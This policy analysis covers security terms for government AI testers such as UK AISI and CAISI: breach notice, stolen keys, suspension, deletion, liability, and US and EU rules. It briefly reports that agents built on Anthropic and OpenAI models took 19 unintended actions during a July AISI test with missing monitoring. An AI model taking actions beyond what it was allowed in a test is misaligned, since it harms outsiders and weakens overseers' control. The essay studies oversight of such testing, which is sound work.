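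It is best to divide the work. The developer can check for open accounts after each test, and GAO or the National Audit Office can test the controls every year or two. Only someone who has a security clearance and doesn't report to the tester's managers can check for diversion. In the US that could be the inspector general, and in Britain it could be staff of the Intelligence and Security Committee.

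### The review by METR

After the July incident, UK AISI said in its August 4 report that it intended to work with METR on an independent review, and that the two were still settling the scope.

METR is well suited to judging why the agents misbehaved because it runs similar tests. It has also dealt with a stolen key of its own. It is less independent of the developers, because it tests unreleased models for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models took the 19 actions. This matters if the review has to divide blame between AISI's setup and the models.

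The scope also determines how useful the review is as an audit. A review of the July runs alone could explain the missing monitoring and the faulty instructions, but it wouldn't show whether AISI had left old accounts open or whether its staff had used other tests properly. METR could check the accounts with little extra work by comparing AISI's list with the developers'.

The reviewers should also establish who learned of the incident and when. AISI told GitHub before publishing its report and also contacted other affected parties. AISI wrote in its public summary that it was working closely with Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not say how soon it had told them about the incident. An access agreement could have set a deadline for notifying the companies.

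### What an access agreement could require

Little is public about the terms on which AISI and CAISI get access. The memoranda of understanding that the British government published with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 describe broad cooperation and aren't legally binding. The two companies' accounts of their work with the institutes leave it unclear whether more detailed agreements cover breaches. Existing laws contain parts of what is needed:

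| Duty | What existing law provides | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a breach | US agencies must tell Congress of a major incident within seven days. British bodies must normally tell a regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours | Notice to the developer within a set number of hours |
| Suspension | A developer that gives access voluntarily can usually withdraw it | Agreed grounds for suspension and a deadline for restoring access |
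| Record of safeguards switched off | General rules on government records | A shared record of each change, its reason and who approved it |
| Deletion | The EU's AI Act requires authorities to delete data they no longer need | A signed certificate for each test |
| Liability | US officials who disclose trade secrets without authorization commit a crime | Compensation for the developer and for outsiders whom a test harms |

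The shared record and the certificate would extend the contract terms that Hurel and colleagues propose for private evaluators, to make an audit easier.

Seventy-two hours is a common deadline for reporting a breach, but it is too long for a stolen key. At the average rate of the METR theft, a thief would use about $86,000 worth of model time in that period. The tester should call the developer within an hour of suspecting a theft, even if it doesn't know the details yet, so that the developer can cancel the key. A written account can follow within three days. These deadlines don't help if nobody notices the theft.

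The new AI laws won't fill this gap. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 place duties only on developers, though California's failed SB 1047 would have covered auditors too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the new laws' deadlines for reporting incidents. The RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, while the deadlines in SB 53 and the EU code depend on severity.

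The record of switched-off safeguards should include when each one was turned back on. An auditor could then spot a safeguard that stayed off after its test ended without reading any transcripts, and would need to open a sealed log only to see what someone had asked.

A deletion certificate covers only the copies the tester knows about. Deletion may also conflict with the law, because US agencies can't destroy federal records without approval from the National Archives. The agreement should therefore specify which records the government must keep and how it will protect them.

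CAISI's budget is too small to cover the loss of a frontier model's secrets. If it were liable for that loss, it might refuse to run the riskiest tests, which are often the ones most worth running. Hurel and colleagues suggest liability waivers for good-faith research, which would avoid this problem. A reasonable compromise would excuse honest mistakes but make the government pay if its staff ignored an agreed control or used their access for anything other than testing.

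Outsiders harmed by a test also need someone to compensate them. The SAFE AI Act, a draft US bill, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim and colleagues. Depending on its exceptions, this rule could make Anthropic pay for harm from a test like the one in July, even though AISI chose the setup. The agreement should specify who pays when the tester has changed the model's safeguards or controls its environment.

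### The EU's rules

The EU's code of practice widens outside access more than any current US law. It is voluntary, but regulators assume that a developer who follows it complies with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the code as requiring developers who sign to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. Developers are exempt if the model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if they can't find a qualified evaluator.

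To be qualified under the code's safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), evaluators must have appropriate information security and have agreed to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The chapter doesn't specify what security is appropriate. For testing after release, when evaluators should get the versions with the fewest safety measures, it allows developers to set different security conditions for different versions. A developer could therefore require hardware keys for a helpful-only model but not for the public one.

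The code has more specific rules for model weights. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists among them background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change an unreleased model's weights. Developers must also train people to recognize insider threats and get regular outside reviews of their security. A tester who only sends questions to a helpful-only model can ask for help with a biological weapon but can't read the model's weights, so the rule on background checks doesn't clearly cover that tester.

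The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate models itself and to ask developers for access through an API or other technical means. It also requires authorities to request only the data they need, protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. These requirements are binding on the Commission as a government tester, but they don't apply to AISI or CAISI.

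### The US proposals

Three proposals before Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would change testers' access the most. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or public use, according to Hashim and colleagues. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Most of the bill's measures would start only after 18 months.

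Embedding evaluators at the developer, like testing in a room at its offices, could leave outsiders no remote login to steal, but it would be unsuitable for classified questions. Embedded evaluators would also see far more than a tester using an API. An evaluator who learned about unreleased models at one company and then moved to a competitor's office could expose secrets without copying a file.

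*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, covers safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency for developers, but not evaluators' security. The legislation's sponsors released the outline on November 19 and a draft of the text on December 2. They were still seeking advice from experts when they released the outline, and could use that advice to add named accounts, background checks and a waiting period before an evaluator moves to a competing company.

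The other two proposals, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, rely on independent organizations instead of government testers. In the July version of FRONTIER, a Commerce official would license and oversee these organizations, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Security conditions would fit well in the license, since the official could withdraw it after a serious breach. Under that version, GAO would also report each year on whether the auditors remain independent of the industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A similar report on CAISI would be at least as useful, given the doubts about its independence from the White House.

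The July version also counts unauthorized access as a "critical safety incident," according to Rep. Trahan's office. SB 53 has a similar category, but it covers only access to model weights, and only when someone is hurt. A law meant to cover stolen testing accounts should mention credentials explicitly.

Two narrower proposals have the same gap:

- Anthropic has pitched Congress a draft bill under which registered evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk after finishing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting. The deadline concerns dangers in the model, not a theft from the evaluator.
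- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators request developers' internal figures on how much of their research AI does without human review. Rep. George Whitesides's office's *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes these powers without mentioning how evaluators would protect the figures, which competitors and foreign governments would like to have.

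### A comparison with chemical weapons inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a procedure for examining sites without exposing all their secrets. A country that accuses another of breaking the treaty can request a challenge inspection, which may take inspectors into a private chemical plant. Under "managed access", the host country may cover equipment, lock away papers and log off computers. It can also limit sample analysis to checking whether certain chemicals are present. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

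Testers can borrow this last rule. A developer that won't hand over a helpful-only model without filters should have to offer another way to answer the same question, such as an enclave that releases only scores. Testers can also learn from how the treaty handles liability for leaks. The inspecting organization isn't liable when a staff member leaks a secret, but it must discipline that person and can lift their legal immunity in serious cases.

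The comparison fails because a tester could leave with more dangerous knowledge than a chemical inspector could. Inspectors who tour a plant may learn how it works, but they can't use the tour to make a nerve agent. A tester with a helpful-only model can ask it how to make one, so hiding the developer's secrets doesn't make the access safe. Chemical inspectors also work for an international organization, whereas AISI and CAISI each belong to a single government that might itself want to use the model. No country requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so there is also little evidence of how well the procedure works in practice.

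### Could a developer suspend its way out of a test?

A developer with the right to suspend a tester's access could use it to avoid being examined. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in ten days and hears that the early test results are bad. It could report a suspicious login, suspend the tester's account and release the model before the investigation of the login ends.

Under voluntary testing, a developer doesn't need a security excuse to suspend testers' access, because it can withhold the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. An agreement that lists the grounds for suspension would limit this freedom. If the developer cites a login from an unknown address, an auditor can check whether it happened.

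The EU code partly protects outside evaluators. Developers who sign it promise not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their testing or published findings. The promise has conditions, including that evaluators don't intentionally use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public. A developer could still cancel a stolen key, since that isn't retaliation, but closing an evaluator's account because of an embarrassing result would break the promise.

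The effect of suspending a tester's account depends on whether the developer can release the model in the meantime. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework that would make a CAISI evaluation mandatory but let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. A developer could then suspend CAISI's access and wait for the deadline to pass. MONITOR requires approval before release, so a suspension would delay the developer's own launch.

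If testing has a deadline, days lost to a suspension shouldn't count towards it. If a 20-day test stops for three days, the tester should have until day 23. The developer should be able to cancel a credential immediately, but should then have to issue a new one within a day unless the tester has lost control of its systems. If the two sides disagree, an inspector general or another outside reviewer could examine the evidence and decide. The reviewer also needs a deadline, so that the government can't delay a release by prolonging the dispute.

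A serious failure at the tester is harder to handle. AISI needed about two months to recover from the July incident, and few developers would hold back a model that long. Another government tester could take over if it had the staff. Otherwise, the developer could run the tester's questions on its own machines while an official watched. This testing would be less independent, but it would still happen before the model went on sale.
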